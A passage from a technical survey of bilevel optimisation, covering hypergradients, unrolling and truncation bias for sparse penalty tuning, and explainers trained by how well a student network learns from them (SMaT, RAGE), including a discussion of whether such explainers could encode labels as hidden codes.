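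minimise C(β(λ)) over λ, where β(λ) minimises f(β) + λ‖β‖₁

Here f is the error on the training data and C is the error on the held-out data.

### What held-out data select

Take again the vector b = (3, 0.8, −0.5), which soft thresholding shrinks towards zero by λ. Suppose that a second set of measurements gives (2.6, 0.1, 0). For λ between 0.5 and 0.8, the inner solution is (3 − λ, 0.8 − λ, 0), and its squared distance from the held-out values is

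(0.4 − λ)² + (0.7 − λ)²

The squared distance is smallest at λ = 0.55, where it is 0.045 and the solution is (2.45, 0.25, 0). No λ outside this range gives a smaller distance. Setting λ = 1 gives the solution (2, 0, 0) and a squared distance of 0.37.

The weight λ that predicts best therefore keeps two features, whereas λ = 1 keeps one. The second feature hardly matters, since its held-out value is only 0.1, but removing it requires a λ of at least 0.8, which would shrink the first feature too much. Tuning λ for prediction does not choose the shortest explanation, so anyone who wants a short one has to add a separate requirement, such as a limit on the number of features.

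A separate penalty for each feature removes the conflict between shrinking and selecting. In the example, penalties of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 reproduce the held-out values exactly, though they still keep two features. In *A Variational Analysis Approach for Bilevel Hyperparameter Optimization with Sparse Regularization*, Pérez-Aros, Vilches and Villacís measured the benefit on synthetic data with 100 or 200 features, of which 2% to 10% were relevant. Some irrelevant features were correlated with relevant ones. They scored each selection by F1, which is 1 when a model keeps exactly the right features and falls when it misses some or adds others. Across twelve settings, a single penalty tuned on held-out data scored between 0.28 and 0.49, and separate penalties scored between 0.94 and 1. Models with separate penalties also predicted better in ten of the twelve settings.

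However, grid search cannot find them. With 15 values for each penalty, it needs 3,375 fits for three features and more than 10³⁵² for the 300 words of a film review. Pérez-Aros and colleagues put the practical limit of grid search at two or three penalties, and that of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next values to try, at 10 to 20. Tuning more penalties than that requires knowing whether to raise or lower each one, which the hypergradient shows.

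### The hypergradient

Write φ for the outer variables and θ for the inner ones, with F and f as the outer and inner objectives. At the inner solution θ*(φ), the slope of f with respect to θ is zero:

∇_θ f(φ, θ*(φ)) = 0

This holds for every φ, so the left-hand side does not change when φ does. A change in φ affects the slope directly and also by moving θ*, and the two effects must cancel:

B + H (dθ*/dφ) = 0

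Here B contains the mixed second derivatives of f, with respect to θ and φ, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to θ alone. The implicit function theorem guarantees that θ* has a derivative if H is invertible. Solving for that derivative and applying the chain rule to F gives the hypergradient:

dF/dφ = ∂F/∂φ − Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

As a check, suppose the inner problem shrinks the number 3 towards zero with a squared penalty, f = ½(θ − 3)² + ½φθ², and the held-out value is 2.6. At φ = 0.2 the solution is θ* = 2.5, with H = 1.2 and B = 2.5, so θ* falls at a rate of 2.08 per unit of φ. The outer error ½(θ − 2.6)² has slope −0.1 at θ*, so the hypergradient is −0.1 × −2.08 = 0.21. This is positive, so φ is too large. The best value is about 0.15.

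The expensive part is H⁻¹. For an inner model with a million weights, H has 10¹² entries, too many to store in ordinary memory, let alone invert. But the formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, g = ∂F/∂θ. That product is the v that solves Hv = g, and the conjugate gradient method can find it using only products of H with vectors. Each of those costs about as much as a few ordinary gradients. Another option is the Neumann series,

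H⁻¹g = η [ g + (I − ηH)g + (I − ηH)²g + … ]

which converges if the step size η is small enough and H is positive definite. With a single variable, H = 0.5 and η = 1, the series for 1/H is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. Stopping after three terms gives 1.75. The crudest approximation keeps only the first term, which ignores all differences in curvature between directions.

Sometimes the structure of the problem makes H easy to handle. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Model Pruning via Bi-level Optimization*, choose which weights of a network to remove. Their outer variable is a binary mask m, and the inner problem retrains the weights that remain:

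minimise ℓ(m ⊙ θ*(m)), where θ*(m) minimises ℓ(m ⊙ θ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖²

The squared penalty adds γ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which helps keep it invertible. The mask and the weights affect the training loss ℓ only through their product, and Zhang and colleagues use this to compute the hypergradient from first derivatives. If the second derivatives of ℓ are set to zero, H is γ times the identity, and B is a diagonal matrix that holds the ordinary gradient of ℓ. For the same accuracy and sparsity, their method was two to seven times as fast as the standard one, which repeatedly removes the smallest weights and retrains the network.

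The derivation assumes that θ* is an exact solution, but in practice solvers stop early. Bertrand and colleagues bound the resulting error in the hypergradient when both the inner problem and the linear system are solved approximately. Their proof is for convex inner problems, but a neural network's loss is not convex, and its Hessian often has directions with no curvature, in which case H⁻¹ does not exist.

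### Unrolling and truncation

Unrolling avoids the inverse altogether. Sanguin, Pakrashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Bilevel Optimization for Calibrating Neural Networks*, use it to weight training examples so that a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The method replaces the inner solution with the result of T steps of an ordinary optimiser, for instance

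θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇_θ f(φ, θₜ₋₁)

θ_T is then an explicit, if long, function of φ, and automatic differentiation can compute its derivative like that of any other program. When f is quadratic, this derivative is exactly what the first T terms of the Neumann series give, so unrolling and the series make the same approximation.

Automatic differentiation can run in reverse or forward mode. Reverse mode runs all T steps, stores every θₜ, and then works backwards through them to compute the derivatives. For a model with a million weights, storing the weights for a thousand steps takes about 4 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results within each step. Forward mode updates dθₜ/dφ along with θₜ and stores no history, but this matrix has one column for every outer variable. With a thousand outer variables, the matrix also takes about 4 gigabytes, and computing time grows with the number of variables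 too. Forward mode therefore suits problems where the outer variables are a few penalties, while learning an explainer with many weights needs reverse mode.

The usual way to save memory is truncation, which means using only a few inner steps. A one-variable example shows the error this causes. Let f = ½(θ − φ)², start at θ = 0 and use a step size of 0.1. The exact solution is θ* = φ, so its derivative with respect to φ is 1. Each step gives θₜ = 0.9θₜ₋₁ + 0.1φ, and after T steps

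dθ_T/dφ = 1 − 0.9ᵀ

The derivative is 0.1 after one step, 0.65 after ten and 0.9 after 22. Running the optimiser for longer but differentiating only the last ten steps doesn't help, because the derivative is still 0.65 even if θ has already reached φ.

Truncation makes the hypergradient too small but leaves its sign right when there is one inner variable, whereas with two the sign can also be wrong. For example, suppose a second inner variable also has φ as its solution but only a tenth of the curvature. After ten steps, its derivative with respect to φ is just 0.10, compared with 0.65 for the first variable. If the outer objective is F = θ₁ − 2θ₂, the true hypergradient is 1 − 2 = −1, but the truncated one is 0.65 − 0.19 = +0.46, so the outer optimiser would lower φ when it should raise it.

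Truncation also changes the solution to the outer problem. If the outer loss is lowest at θ = 1, the correct choice is φ = 1. Truncating to ten inner steps gives φ = 1.54, which compensates for the unfinished fit, and truncating to one step gives φ = 10. These values are correct only if the inner model always stops training after that same number of steps. SMaT and RAGE, two methods that train explainers by how well another model learns from them, use truncated unrolling and so have this bias.

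### Kinks, zero derivatives and ties

Sparse inner problems can also make the slope of the outer objective jump. In the penalty example, the second entry is 0.8 − λ until λ reaches 0.8 and 0 from then on, which creates a kink at 0.8. If the second held-out value had been −0.6 instead of 0.1, the best λ would be exactly 0.8, where the slope of half the squared distance jumps from −0.2 to 0.4. No nearby λ has a slope close to zero, so gradient descent with a fixed step size would move back and forth across the solution. Standard convergence proofs don't apply here because they assume that the slope changes gradually. The natural weaker goal is to find a point where zero lies between the slopes on the two sides.

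Away from the kinks, an entry that is zero stays zero when λ changes slightly, so only the active features have non-zero derivatives. If λ starts above 3 in the example, all three entries are zero, so the slope is zero and gradient descent never moves. A theorem that guarantees convergence to a point with zero slope still holds, but the explanation is empty. With separate penalties, this can happen to one feature at a time. If the penalty on a useful feature starts far too high, the hypergradient for that penalty is zero and the search doesn't change it.

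The inner problem may also have several solutions. Suppose two words always appear together in the training texts, and the inner problem is

minimise ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 3)² + |θ₁| + |θ₂|

Any two non-negative weights that add up to 2 are a solution. The Hessian has no inverse, because moving weight from one word to the other doesn't change the inner objective. If the words appear separately in the held-out texts, the outer error depends on how the inner solver divides the weight, so it is not a function of λ without a rule for ties. Proofs that rely on a derivative of θ* then don't apply.

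Bertrand and colleagues make one assumption that rules out such ties and another that rules out features exactly at the threshold. For the lasso, the assumption about ties holds with probability one if the data come from a continuous distribution, as most physical measurements do but LIME's lists of ones and zeros do not. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the threshold is hard to check in advance.

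### Differentiating only the active features

The zero derivatives also bring a large saving. Let S be the set of active features, X_S the matching columns of the data, s their signs and n the number of training examples. For the lasso with training error ‖y − Xβ‖²/2n, the implicit function theorem gives

dβ_S/dλ = −n (X_Sᵀ X_S)⁻¹ s

and every other derivative is zero. The linear system has one equation per active feature instead of one per feature. On News20, a collection of newsgroup posts with 1,355,191 features, this approach led to a model with about 180 active ones in tests by Pérez-Aros and colleagues, so the matrix to solve had roughly 32,000 entries instead of 1.8 × 10¹².

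Bertrand and colleagues derive a general version of this formula from the fact that a solution does not change under a gradient step followed by soft thresholding (or the corresponding operation for other penalties). This condition can be differentiated even though the objective has kinks. They found the method significantly faster than other ways of computing the hypergradient. An earlier paper, *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization* (2020), had already used the sparsity of lasso solutions to keep memory use low and avoid directly solving a linear system that may be unstable.

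Their experiments also show when unrolling is unsafe for sparse problems. They ran forward mode alongside the inner solver and compared its derivative with the exact one. The error changed erratically, sometimes growing, until the solver settled on the right set of active features. After that, it shrank by a roughly constant factor with each pass. Stopping too early may therefore give a derivative for the wrong set of features.

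### Replacing the kink with a product

Poon and Peyré (2021), in *Smooth Bilevel Programming for Sparse Regularization*, use two nested problems for a different purpose. They do not choose the penalty weight. They split the lasso itself, at a fixed weight, into an outer and an inner problem that are both smooth. The split relies on the identity

|β| = minimum of ½(u² + v²) over all u and v with uv = β

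Replacing each coefficient β with a product uv turns the L1 penalty into two squared penalties, because |β| is the minimum of (u² + v²)/2 over all u and v with uv = β. For β = 2, the minimum is 2, reached at u = v = √2. For a fixed v, finding u is a ridge regression, whose unique solution comes from one linear system. The outer problem then minimises over v.

For a single entry b and a penalty weight of 1, the outer objective works out as

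½v² + ½b²/(1 + v²)

The function has no kinks, and its slope is v(1 − b²/(1 + v²)²). For b = 3, the slope is zero at v² = 2, which gives uv = 2, the same answer as soft thresholding. For b = 0.8, the slope is zero only at v = 0, so the entry is zero, which also matches soft thresholding.

The new problem is not convex. For b = 3, the slope is also zero at v = 0, but this point is a local maximum, so any small push leads away from it. Poon and Peyré prove that for the lasso and its grouped version, every point with zero slope is either a global minimum or has a direction that leads downhill. Standard smooth solvers can therefore reach the true solution. In a comparison with specialised solvers, Poon and Peyré's was consistently among the fastest, especially when the penalty was weak. Because the slope contains the factor v, a gradient search that starts at v = 0 stays there. For the same reason,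 plain gradient steps bring v ever closer to zero without reaching it, so the user needs a cut-off to decide which features to drop.

*Smooth over-parameterized solvers for non-smooth structured optimization* (2022) extends the idea to penalties on combinations of coefficients, such as differences between neighbours. It reports that splitting the problem into two levels improves its conditioning. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) covers a wide family of such products and shows that every local minimum of the smooth problem corresponds to one of the sparse problem, so the change of variables adds no false solutions.

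### Features at the threshold

Another way to remove a kink is to smooth it, but this can change the explanation. Pérez-Aros and colleagues give an example with two features, where the training values are 0.8 and 0.5 and both penalties are 0.6. The exact solution is (0.2, 0). Light smoothing changes it to (0.245, 0.093) and stronger smoothing to (0.416, 0.240), so the second feature appears in the explanation when it should be absent.

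Pérez-Aros and colleagues keep the kink where a coefficient reaches zero and work with a set of possible slopes there. Suppose a feature has a training value of 1.2 and a penalty of exactly 1.2. Its coefficient is zero, but it would become positive if the penalty fell at all. The coefficient's slope with respect to the penalty is therefore −1 just below 1.2 and 0 just above it. Restricting the calculation to the active features always picks 0. If the held-out value is also 1.2, the penalty should fall, but with a slope of 0 the search never lowers it. Pérez-Aros and colleagues call this gradient starvation. Their rule provisionally adds features at the threshold to the linear system if activating them looks likely to reduce the held-out error, then removes any whose computed effect has the wrong sign.

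They tested the rule on synthetic data with relevant features that started just below the threshold. With 300 features, 200 examples and a correlation of 0.95 between these features and irrelevant ones, the F1 score for feature selection was 0.51 for a single penalty, 0.67 for Bertrand and colleagues' method and 0.87 for the new one. The new method had the best selection score in all nine settings, but a single penalty gave the lower prediction error in four of them.

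The data suited the method because the starting penalties were only 5% above the threshold, close enough for the algorithm to treat the features as being on it. A feature far below the threshold has a true derivative of zero, so no rule for choosing among slopes can help.

Results on real classification data were less striking. The table gives the F1 score and, in brackets, the percentage of features in the model.

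| Data set | Features | Single penalty | Bertrand and colleagues | Pérez-Aros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 68 | 0.947 (81.4) | 0.933 (14.7) | 0.935 (14.7) |
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | 780 | 0.998 (34.5) | 0.994 (1.2) | 0.994 (3.0) |
| Real-sim | 20,958 | 0.951 (32.8) | 0.787 (0.29) | 0.790 (0.28) |
| RCV1 | 47,236 | 0.969 (6.4) | 0.917 (0.23) | 0.920 (0.23) |
| News20 | 1,355,191 | 0.957 (0.50) | 0.821 (0.013) | 0.830 (0.012) |

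The new rule improved the score by at most 0.009, and on News20 each outer step took 15 seconds instead of 4. Both bilevel methods gave far smaller models than the single penalty, but on the three text collections they were clearly less accurate. This is odd because both methods could have set all the penalties equal, which is the same as using a single penalty. Either the searches stopped too soon or they fitted thousands of penalties too closely to the validation data. The models may also be small partly by accident, since each search began with penalties high enough to switch off many features, and a feature far below its threshold tends to stay off.

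### When the inner problem has many solutions

Pérez-Aros and colleagues avoid ties by adding a small squared penalty, which makes the inner solution unique. With the two words that always appear together, it would divide the weight equally between them, whether or not an equal split predicts best. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ADMM-based Bilevel Descent Aggregation Algorithm for Sparse Hyperparameter Selection*, let the outer objective break the tie. Each step of their inner loop computes two candidates from the current coefficients. One comes from a step of ADMM, the splitting method that SSplain also uses, on the inner problem. The other comes from a gradient step on the held-out error. The new coefficients are a weighted average of the two:

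θ ← μ θ_outer + (1 − μ) θ_inner

The outer gradient steps shrink in proportion to 1/(j + 1) at step j, so the coefficients converge to the inner solution with the lowest held-out error. Choosing among the inner solutions in this way is the optimistic version of the bilevel problem. For the two words, the total weight would settle at 2, and the held-out texts would determine the split between them.

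Xiao and colleagues prove convergence without assuming a unique inner solution, but their proof assumes that each round finds the best possible penalties for the current number of inner steps. This condition is hard to meet because the held-out error is generally not convex in the penalties. In practice they take a gradient step instead, which the theorem does not cover.

They timed the algorithm on synthetic data with 500 features, five of them relevant. It took 7.8 seconds, compared with 10.0 for a Bayesian method, 20.2 for grid search and 23.9 for random search, and it had the lowest test error. On a body fat data set expanded to 680 features, it took 9.2 seconds, while the other methods took 12.5 to 28.1. These experiments tuned only two penalties, few enough for grid search to work, and did not include Bertrand and colleagues' method. They also don't test the main claim, because every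 inner problem used an elastic net, which has a unique solution whenever its squared penalty is positive.

Gradient-free methods avoid derivatives altogether. García Trillos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CB2O*, send out a group of candidate solutions, which they call particles, and repeat three steps:

1. Rank the particles by the inner objective and keep the best fraction, for instance 13 out of 50.
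2. Average the positions of those particles, with weights exp(−αF), where F is the outer objective. With α = 10, a particle with F = 0.1 counts 55 times as much as one with F = 0.5.
3. Move all the particles towards this average, adding random noise that is larger for particles further away.

The particle method can handle kinks and zero derivatives, and neither objective has to be convex. García Trillos and colleagues prove that the particles converge exponentially fast to the best of the inner solutions if that solution is unique and the settings are suitable. But the proof applies to the limit of infinitely many particles, and a real run has a limited number to search what may be a very large space.

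The method also solves only "simple bilevel problems", in which the inner objective does not depend on the outer variable. It could look for the sparsest of many equally accurate models, but it could not tune a penalty weight or train an explainer, because in those problems changing the outer variable also changes the inner problem.

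## Explainers trained by how well another model learns from them, from 2022

A good explanation of a network should help people predict what the network will do on new inputs. Wong and colleagues measured this property, simulability, with crowd workers, but a second network can replace them. In a test that Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, a student network learns to imitate the network under study (the teacher) from a few examples, with or without explanations of the teacher's predictions. The student then gets new examples without explanations, and simulability is the share of these on which the student gives the teacher's answer.

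Pruthi and colleagues used the test to compare existing explanation methods. In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues used it to train an explainer. They call the method SMaT ("scaffold-maximizing training"), after the temporary support, or scaffolding, that teachers give to learners.

### The student as the inner problem

Write T for the teacher and S_θ for a student with weights θ. Let e_φ(x) be the explanation of the teacher's prediction on a text x, and e_ψ(x) an explanation of the same kind for the student, where φ and ψ are adjustable weights. SMaT sets up two problems:

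- inner: θ*(φ) and ψ*(φ) minimise the average of L_sim(S_θ(x), T(x)) + β L_expl(e_ψ(x), e_φ(x)) over the student's training texts
- outer: φ minimises the average of L_sim(S_θ*(φ)(x), T(x)) over held-out texts

L_sim is the student's error in predicting the teacher's output, and L_expl measures how far the student's explanation is from the teacher's. The student is therefore trained to give the same answers as the teacher and focus on the same words. The outer problem changes only the explainer, not the teacher.

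A two-word example shows how this can lead to a true explanation. Suppose the teacher adds 3 to a review's score for "superb" and ignores "moving", but the two words always appear together in the student's training reviews. From the teacher's outputs, the student can learn only that its two weights must add up to 3. If the explanation gives a share s of the credit to "superb" and the student matches it, the weights are 3s and 3(1 − s). On a held-out review containing either word alone, the student's error is 3(1 − s). Minimising this error in the outer problem moves s towards 1, which is correct because the teacher uses only "superb".

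This works only if some held-out reviews contain one word without the other. If they all contain both, every value of s gives the same outer loss, and an explanation that credits "moving" alone does as well as the true one.

Training a student to completion for every change in φ would take far too long. SMaT instead trains the student and the explainer side by side, without ever restarting the student. Each round has four steps:

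1. Take one gradient step on the student's weights, using the current explanations.
2. From the new weights, work out one further step, and keep track of how it depends on φ.
3. Measure the held-out error after that further step, and update φ with its gradient.
4. Discard the further step and start the next round from the weights reached in step 1.

Fernandes and colleagues found that the look-ahead in step 2 made training more stable. It also determines what the explainer learns. The explainer affects the held-out error only through the student's weights, so the whole hypergradient comes from the look-ahead step. Working it out shows that each update of φ increases the product

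∇_θ L_expl · ∇_θ L_sim (held-out)

The product is large when a step that brings the student closer to the explanation also lowers the student's held-out error. SMaT therefore favours explanations that help the student immediately, a truncation bias that comes from using only one inner step.

### Choosing attention heads with sparsemax

Any explainer with adjustable weights would fit this scheme. Fernandes and colleagues built theirs from the teacher's attention heads. For each word in a text, a head scores all the words and passes on information mainly from those with high scores. The film-review teacher had 48 heads, and people who use attention as an explanation usually average them all or pick some by intuition. SMaT learns a weight λ_h for each head:

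e_φ = softmax( Σ λ_h s_h ), with λ = sparsemax(φ)

Here s_h lists the average score that head h gives to each word. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Sparsemax also produces shares, but some can be exactly zero:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises ‖p − z‖², subject to pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount set so that the outputs add up to 1. For the scores (1, 0.8, 0.1), the amount is 0.4 and the result is (0.6, 0.4, 0), whereas softmax gives (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). Sparsemax is like soft thresholding with a threshold that depends on the scores.

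The explainer ends up using only a few heads, but its explanations are not sparse, because the final softmax gives all 300 words of a film review a positive weight. Anyone who wants a short list of words still has to choose a cutoff. Shorter explanations might also have taught the students better. Pruthi and colleagues kept only the top-scoring words in their tests. Fernandes and colleagues did not, and they suggest this may be why the fixed explainers did worse in theirs.

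### How well the students did

Fernandes and colleagues compared SMaT with five fixed explainers, three based on gradients and two on attention. The table's first two tasks are classifying film reviews and classifying the small photographs of CIFAR-100. For both, the score is the percentage of the student's answers that match the teacher's. In the third task, the teacher rates the quality of machine translations, and the score is the correlation between its ratings and the student's. Each score is the median across five students.

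| Task | Student examples | No explanations | Best fixed explainer | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 500 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 91.5 |
| Film reviews | 1,000 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 92.6 |
| Film reviews | 2,000 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,250 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,500 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Translation quality | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
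| Translation quality | 4,200 | 0.772 | 0.854 | 0.863 |
| Translation quality | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

On film reviews, a student learned as much from 500 examples with SMaT's explanations as from 2,000 with those of the best fixed explainer. The gains on CIFAR-100 were small and almost vanished with the most training examples. On translation quality with 8,400 examples, an explainer based on the size of the gradient did slightly better than SMaT, which Fernandes and colleagues attributed to chance in the choice of student examples.

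Comparing SMaT with the best fixed explainer in each row puts SMaT at a disadvantage, because a user would not know in advance which fixed explainer to pick. For film reviews, the best one was different at each of the three sizes. But the comparison also favours SMaT in one way, because SMaT uses the teacher's outputs on held-out texts to tune its explainer. The student and the explainer also train together, so they may adapt to each other. A stricter test would freeze the finished explainer and use it to teach new students.

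On translation quality with 4,200 examples, replacing sparsemax with softmax cut the correlation from 0.863 to 0.744, below the 0.772 for no explanations at all. Softmax also cut the score of the fixed explainer that averages all the heads, from 0.819 to 0.735. That explainer gives every head of the teacher the same weight, so the change probably affected the student's side, where a learned mixture of heads has to match the explanation. The drop therefore doesn't show that the teacher's explanation needs to come from only a few heads.

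The learned explanations were also more plausible than most others. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with the words that people had marked as reasons in a separate set of film reviews. SMaT's explanations had an AUC of 0.73, against 0.68 for the average of all heads and 0.75 for the single head that best matched the human labels. For CIFAR-100, the researchers asked three volunteers they knew, all graduates or graduate students, to rank four unlabelled explanations of each image by how closely they matched the volunteers' own reasoning. SMaT ranked first. Three people is a very small sample, and agreement with people's reasoning does not measure faithfulness.

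### Whether helping a student shows faithfulness

SMaT's main score is closer to a test of faithfulness, because it compares the student with the teacher rather than with human opinion. But a student can match the teacher by learning the task instead of learning how the teacher makes its predictions. The film-review teacher classified 91% of the student's test reviews correctly, so a student that classified every review correctly, without any information about the teacher, would agree with it 91% of the time. SMaT's student agreed with the teacher about as often after 500 examples. Much of the gain of nearly ten points could come from explanations that highlight words of praise and blame, whether or not the teacher relied on them.

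Measuring agreement on the reviews that the teacher gets wrong would be more informative. After 2,000 examples, SMaT's student agreed with the teacher on 92.8% of reviews, so it must have repeated some of the teacher's mistakes, but possibly only about a fifth of them. Erasing the highly weighted words would test faithfulness more directly. Fernandes and colleagues also advise caution about judging explanations by simulability alone.

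An explanation that helps a student learn may also be of little use to a reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured simulability for question-answering models in two ways. A judge predicted the model's answer with the explanation at hand, and a student made predictions after training on explanations. For explanations that put attribution scores into template sentences, the two measures agreed only weakly or tended to rank the results in opposite orders. Such explanations could help the judge immediately without helping a student learn.

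### RAGE and edge weights in graphs

Kosan, Silva and Singh applied a similar structure to graph neural networks in *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization* (RAGE, 2023). In the graph of a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A graph network repeatedly updates its description of each node using the node's neighbours, then combines the descriptions to classify the whole graph. RAGE gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much information passes along it, and these weights form a mask over the edges that serves as the explanation.

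The weights come from a small explainer network with parameters Φ. For an edge between nodes i and j, with descriptions h_i and h_j, it computes

z_ij = MLP( [max(h_i, h_j); min(h_i, h_j)] )

MLP is a small network whose output always lies between 0 and 1. Taking the larger and the smaller value in each position means that the result doesn't depend on which node comes first. If A is the table of edges, X the attributes of the nodes and Z the table of edge weights, the two problems are:

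- inner: θ*(Φ) minimises the error of GNN_θ(Z ⊙ A, X) on the training graphs, plus a squared penalty on θ
- outer: Φ minimises the error of GNN_θ*(Φ)(Z ⊙ A, X) on separate support graphs, plus penalties on Z and Φ

In each of up to 100 rounds, RAGE randomly splits the graphs into two halves, one for training and one for support. It reinitialises the classifier, trains it for 20 steps with the current edge weights, and then uses unrolling to update the explainer. Unlike SMaT's explanations, RAGE's edge weights also affect the outer loss directly, because the classifier uses them on the support graphs.

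The formula for the outer problem contains only a general penalty term, which the 2023 version of the paper specifies as an L1 penalty on the edge weights with a coefficient of 0.001. Users who care only about accuracy can set this coefficient to zero. The penalty alone does not produce a short explanation, because the explainer's outputs get close to zero but never reach it, so somebody has to choose a cut-off below which to drop edges. The penalty can also fall without any edge losing importance relative to the others. If every edge weight drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the penalty halves, and the classifier can largely compensate with larger weights of its own, although the squared penalty on θ discourages this.

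### RAGE's accuracy and its explanations

The table gives AUCs in per cent for the five classification tasks. The plain networks are three standard designs (GCN, GAT and GIN). The other methods include more elaborate networks and ones that learn which part of the graph to use.

| Data set | Graphs | Best plain network | Best other method | RAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 4,337 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
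| Proteins | 1,113 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| IMDB-B (film actors) | 1,000 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| Sunglasses (photographs) | 624 | 79.7 | 93.7 | 99.4 |
| Planted Clique (synthetic) | 100 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 97.8 |

RAGE's lead on the first two data sets was modest. On IMDB-B it did no better than a plain GIN network, which scored higher on another measure, average precision (84.7 to 84.0). RAGE's gains were large on Sunglasses, where each pixel is a node, and on Planted Clique, where half of the random graphs contain a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. In both, a few edges determine the answer and the rest are a distraction. The Planted Clique result is uncertain because only about ten of its 100 graphs were used for testing.

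RAGE also predicted a numerical score for protein networks from different species, with a squared error of 0.073. The paper lists an error of 0.010 for a rival, ExpertPool, which would be far better. This is probably a misprint for 0.100, since the text describes RAGE as 27% better, and ExpertPool explained only 79% of the variation, against 85% for RAGE.

To test the explanations, Kosan and colleagues kept only the edges with the highest weights and trained a new network on what was left. On four data sets, networks trained on RAGE's explanations were more accurate than those trained on rival explanations of the same size. This resembles the student test, except that the new network learns the true labels and still sees explanations when it makes predictions.

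They also added random edges to the Mutagenicity graphs and compared the explanations before and after. RAGE's explanations changed the least. The test was demanding because they added up to 32 edges per graph, and the original graphs have 31 on average. RAGE also matched or outperformed the other methods on three data sets in how often the top edges alone preserve the prediction.

### Single-level and bilevel training

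The outer loop slows training. On Mutagenicity, RAGE took 3,242 seconds to train, compared with 512 for a version that trains the explainer and the classifier together on a single loss. Kosan and colleagues argue that the extra time is worthwhile because the edge weights have to work for many different splits of the data, so they should generalise better.

A revised version of the paper compares bilevel and single-level training on four sets of molecules. On Tox21, a toxicity data set, the AUC was 74.6% with bilevel training and 65.3% without. Kosan and colleagues report clear gains on the other three sets too. In the 2023 version, however, they note that even the single-level version of RAGE was more accurate than other methods on most data sets, so RAGE's advantage over them doesn't depend entirely on bilevel training.

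It is also unclear which part of bilevel training helps. Compared with the single-level version, bilevel training uses separate data for the explainer, restarts the classifier every round and trains it for longer between updates. Longer training seems to matter least, because RAGE still scored 72.8% on Tox21 with one pass through the inner data instead of five.

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited*, propose a better control for methods that learn a graph and a network together. They keep the whole inner training loop but freeze the graph at its starting point. The improvement that remains cannot come from the learned graph. Its share of the total is

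(ordinary error − frozen error) / (ordinary error − bilevel error)

On PeMS04, a data set of traffic flows, the three errors were 20.93, 20.01 and 19.75, so the frozen version achieved 78% of the improvement. On two similar data sets, the shares were 81% and 101%. For a different method that classifies the nodes of citation networks, they were 37% and 44%.

On PeMS07, where the result was 101%, joint training on one loss reduced the error by only 0.07, while bilevel training reduced it by 1.43. With the graph frozen, the inner loop reduced the error just as much as full bilevel training, so comparing single-level with bilevel training isn't enough to show that bilevel optimisation found a better graph.

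Kim and Jang attribute this to how gradient descent works. Steps of size η behave roughly as if the loss had an extra term (η/4)‖g‖², where g is the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. This effect builds up in the traffic experiments because the inner loop takes ten steps on the same batch. RAGE restarts its classifier in every round, as did the method for citation networks, so the lower shares are probably the better guide to RAGE. Kim and Jang did not test RAGE, and measuring how much of its gain comes from its edge weights would require a run with the explainer frozen.

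They also randomly rewired edges in a citation network. The learned graph contributed 0.6 percentage points when 10% of the edges were rewired and 5.4 points when 75% were, while the inner loop's contribution levelled off at about 3.7 points. Learned edges therefore help most when many of the original ones are misleading. This fits RAGE's large gains on Sunglasses and Planted Clique, where most edges are irrelevant.

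### Codes that only the student can read

SMaT explains an existing network and leaves it unchanged. RAGE trains a new classifier on the true labels, so it cannot explain a decision made by another network, but its classifier does use the edge weights. SMaT's explanations only summarise the teacher's attention scores, and a high score does not prove that a word affected the output.

Both methods reward an explainer for helping another network, so the explainer could learn to pass hidden codes, as jointly trained word selectors can. SMaT removes the simplest kind, a code for the answer, because its student sees explanations only during training, when it also sees the teacher's answers. Fernandes and colleagues note that an earlier explainer, whose student also saw the explanations at test time, sometimes picked only punctuation or very common words to signal the label. SMaT's film-review explainer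 also has just 48 adjustable numbers for all texts, which leaves little room for a code. The explainer could still favour patterns that help train one type of student but mean nothing to a person.

RAGE is more vulnerable to an explainer that encodes the label in the explanation, because its classifier receives the explanation at test time and its explainer receives the whole graph. For example, the explainer could give every edge a weight of 0.9 in harmful molecules and 0.1 in harmless ones. Restarting the classifier would not prevent this, because a new one could learn such a simple code within a few steps.

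Feeding explanations to the classifier guarantees only that it uses no other edges. It still receives all the node attributes, such as the types of atoms in a molecule, so Kosan and colleagues go too far when they say it uses no other information. Their examples suggest that RAGE finds real structure. It highlighted the hidden group of nodes in a Planted Clique graph and the edges of the sunglasses in two photographs, including one with a difficult pose. A few examples cannot rule out a code on the other data sets, where the right explanation is unknown.

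### Later work

Few researchers have followed up on SMaT and RAGE, and the nested training of explainers has remained a small field. The closest later method is GenSPP, which selects words. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024), Ruggeri and Signorelli address a problem called interlocking. When a selector and a predictor train together, the predictor adapts to poor early selections, which then become hard to change. GenSPP therefore trains a new predictor for each selector it considers:

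minimise the size and fragmentation of the selection, subject to (lowest loss of a predictor trained on it) ≤ l + ε

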